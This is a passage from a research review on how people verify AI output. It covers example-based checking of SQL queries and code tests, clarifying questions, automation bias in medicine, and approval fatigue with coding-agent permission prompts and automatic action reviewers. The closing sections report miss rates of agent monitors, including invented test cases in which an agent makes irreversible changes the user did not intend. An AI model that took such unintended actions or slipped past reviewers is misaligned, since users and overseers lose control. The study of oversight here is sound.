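People can also check queries without reading them, as Pasupat and Liang's crowd workers did when they answered questions about invented tables.

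Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, illustrate this with a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query finds the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake, but this small table exposes it:

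| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |

The faulty query returns "Alice", and the correct query returns nothing. Neither student has both pets, so someone who has never seen SQL can tell which result is right.

The researchers' system, APEL, works as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate queries. The more often it writes a query, the higher that query's starting probability.
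2. The software generates random databases and looks for one on which the person's answer would tell it the most about which query is right.
3. It removes records until the database is small enough to check by eye, with at most 30 records.
4. The person picks the correct result from a list or chooses "none of the above".
5. The software updates the probabilities and asks another question if it is still unsure, up to a limit of three.

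Because people make mistakes, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each query rather than discarding those that conflict with the person's response. If p(s) is the probability that query s is correct, then after response r the new probability is proportional to p(s) × p(r | s), where p(r | s) is the chance of getting that response if s is correct.

Suppose the faulty query about pets starts at 0.6 and the correct one at 0.4. The software assumes that people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random from the three options ("Alice", an empty result and "none of the above"). If the correct query is right, the chance that the person picks the empty result is 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. If the faulty one is right, the chance is 0.1. Once the person picks the empty result, the probability of the correct query rises to

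(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

Eleven students with no SQL experience used APEL to label 240 Spider questions. The query it selected was correct for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for the language model's first choice. Spider's original annotators, who were database experts, also scored 75% against the researchers' corrected answers. The databases shown to the students averaged eight records. Spider's own databases averaged more than 33,000 in a separate test, so they would have been impractical to use.

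Individual students picked the right result only 72% of the time. APEL combined answers from an average of 2.5 students per question, so a single user might do worse. But the students were interpreting other people's questions, whereas users would know what they meant by their own. For example, one question asked how many friends Kyle had, and the students couldn't know what the asker wanted if the database contained two Kyles. Some students found the work boring and didn't want to do it again.

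The method can only choose among the queries the model has written, and for 12% of the questions none of those queries was correct. Like other checks that compare several translations, it can't reveal a misreading that all the translations share.

### Tests for programmers

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for computer programs. Its system, TiCoder, shows the user a test, made up of an input and a proposed output, and asks whether the output is right. To choose a test, TiCoder sorts the candidate programs into those that pass and those that fail, then scores the test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. A score of 1 means an even split, so either answer will eliminate half the candidates. If every candidate falls into the same group, the score is 0 and the answer won't help the system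 choose between them.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder asks whether the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should produce [2,2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates.

Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers each work on three tasks. In each task, the programmer had to decide which of several programs, if any, was correct:

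| Help available | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Saying whether two tests should pass | 84% |
| Supplying the correct outputs for two tests | 64% |

Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. The researchers had selected tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program, so a system that chose its own tests might help less. In a larger simulation, where the simulated user always answered correctly, asking up to five questions raised the accuracy of the system's first choice by about 46 percentage points.

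Seeing a proposed output can influence people's answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], the correct output is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure, because a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

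### Questions before acting

A system can also ask users what they mean by a word before it writes a query. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe one that asks users to choose between "sales amount" and "number of sales". This is easy to answer because it concerns the user's goal, whereas choosing which column to use requires knowledge of the database.

Such questions can work badly, as they did with MISP, the dialogue tool in the first two experiments. Participants in the SQLucid experiment completed an average of only three of their eight tasks with it. Sixteen of Ning and colleagues' 26 participants ranked it the least useful option. One participant asked it to change a column in the output and found that it had also changed how the query joined the tables. MISP is much older than today's language models, so some of these problems may no longer apply, but its questions still took time to answer.

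A system should ask a question when d × L is greater than c, where d is the probability that the question prevents a mistake, L is the harm a mistake does and c is the burden of answering. For example, if a question takes ten seconds to answer and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the question is worth asking if it prevents a mistake more than once in every 60 times. An agent with two people named Alex in its address book should usually ask which one the user means, but it shouldn't ask at noon what "tomorrow" means.

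This calculation treats each question separately, but frequent questions can make people answer less carefully, which lowers d. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the coding agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. That doesn't show whether it asks too often, because some of the questions may have prevented mistakes.

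### Deferring to a suggestion

People who rely too much on a machine's suggestions may approve its mistakes, a problem known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on it, including an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Correct suggestions may have helped them, so their accuracy without AI may have been lower than 79.7%.

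AI suggestions can still be useful overall if they are usually right, even if people are poor at spotting the mistakes. Sánchez also describes a large randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

Doctors may also leave a suggestion unchanged because correcting it doesn't seem worth the effort. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors reviewed AI-drafted answers to patients' questions about cataract surgery. When the doctors could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week. A doctor who would have said two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

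Other doctors rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and complete than answers written from scratch, so accepting most of the drafts was often reasonable. But the ratings don't show whether an answer matched what the approving doctor would have advised. The advice about hair washing didn't match, even though it might have looked fine to another doctor.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, review research on software that drafts clinical notes from consultations. They report that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained invented information, while 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts contained information that the notes left out. A reviewer can see an invented symptom on the page and question it, but can notice a missing one only by remembering it or comparing the note with the conversation.

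Human review can still greatly reduce errors. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Approving one action after another

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to approval fatigue, which resembles the alert fatigue of doctors who see too many warnings.

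According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

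Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automatic checker the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people might be even less likely to notice a harmless-looking command that updates the wrong customer's record.

Claude Code users are much more critical of plans than of permission requests, and reject 39% of the plans they see. A plan describes the work as a whole, and users probably see far fewer plans than permission requests. But people may also reject a plan because they have a better idea or change their mind, so the 39% isn't an error rate.

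*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a sample of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. In manual mode, Codex would have asked for permission 720 times. With an automatic reviewer, it stopped to ask the user three times. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions, or 99%, but it is a program, so this figure isn't comparable with the 97% for Claude Code's users.

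Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic mode lead to at least one interruption. This counts chats rather than actions, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure either.

If an agent asks for approval too often, people may stop reviewing each action. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch off the restrictions altogether, while others write rules that approve whole classes of commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Some may therefore be watching the work as a whole instead of checking every step.

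Automatic reviewers make mistakes too. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that they are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that Anthropic's checker let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer missed about 10% of the invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by making an irreversible change the user hadn't intended.
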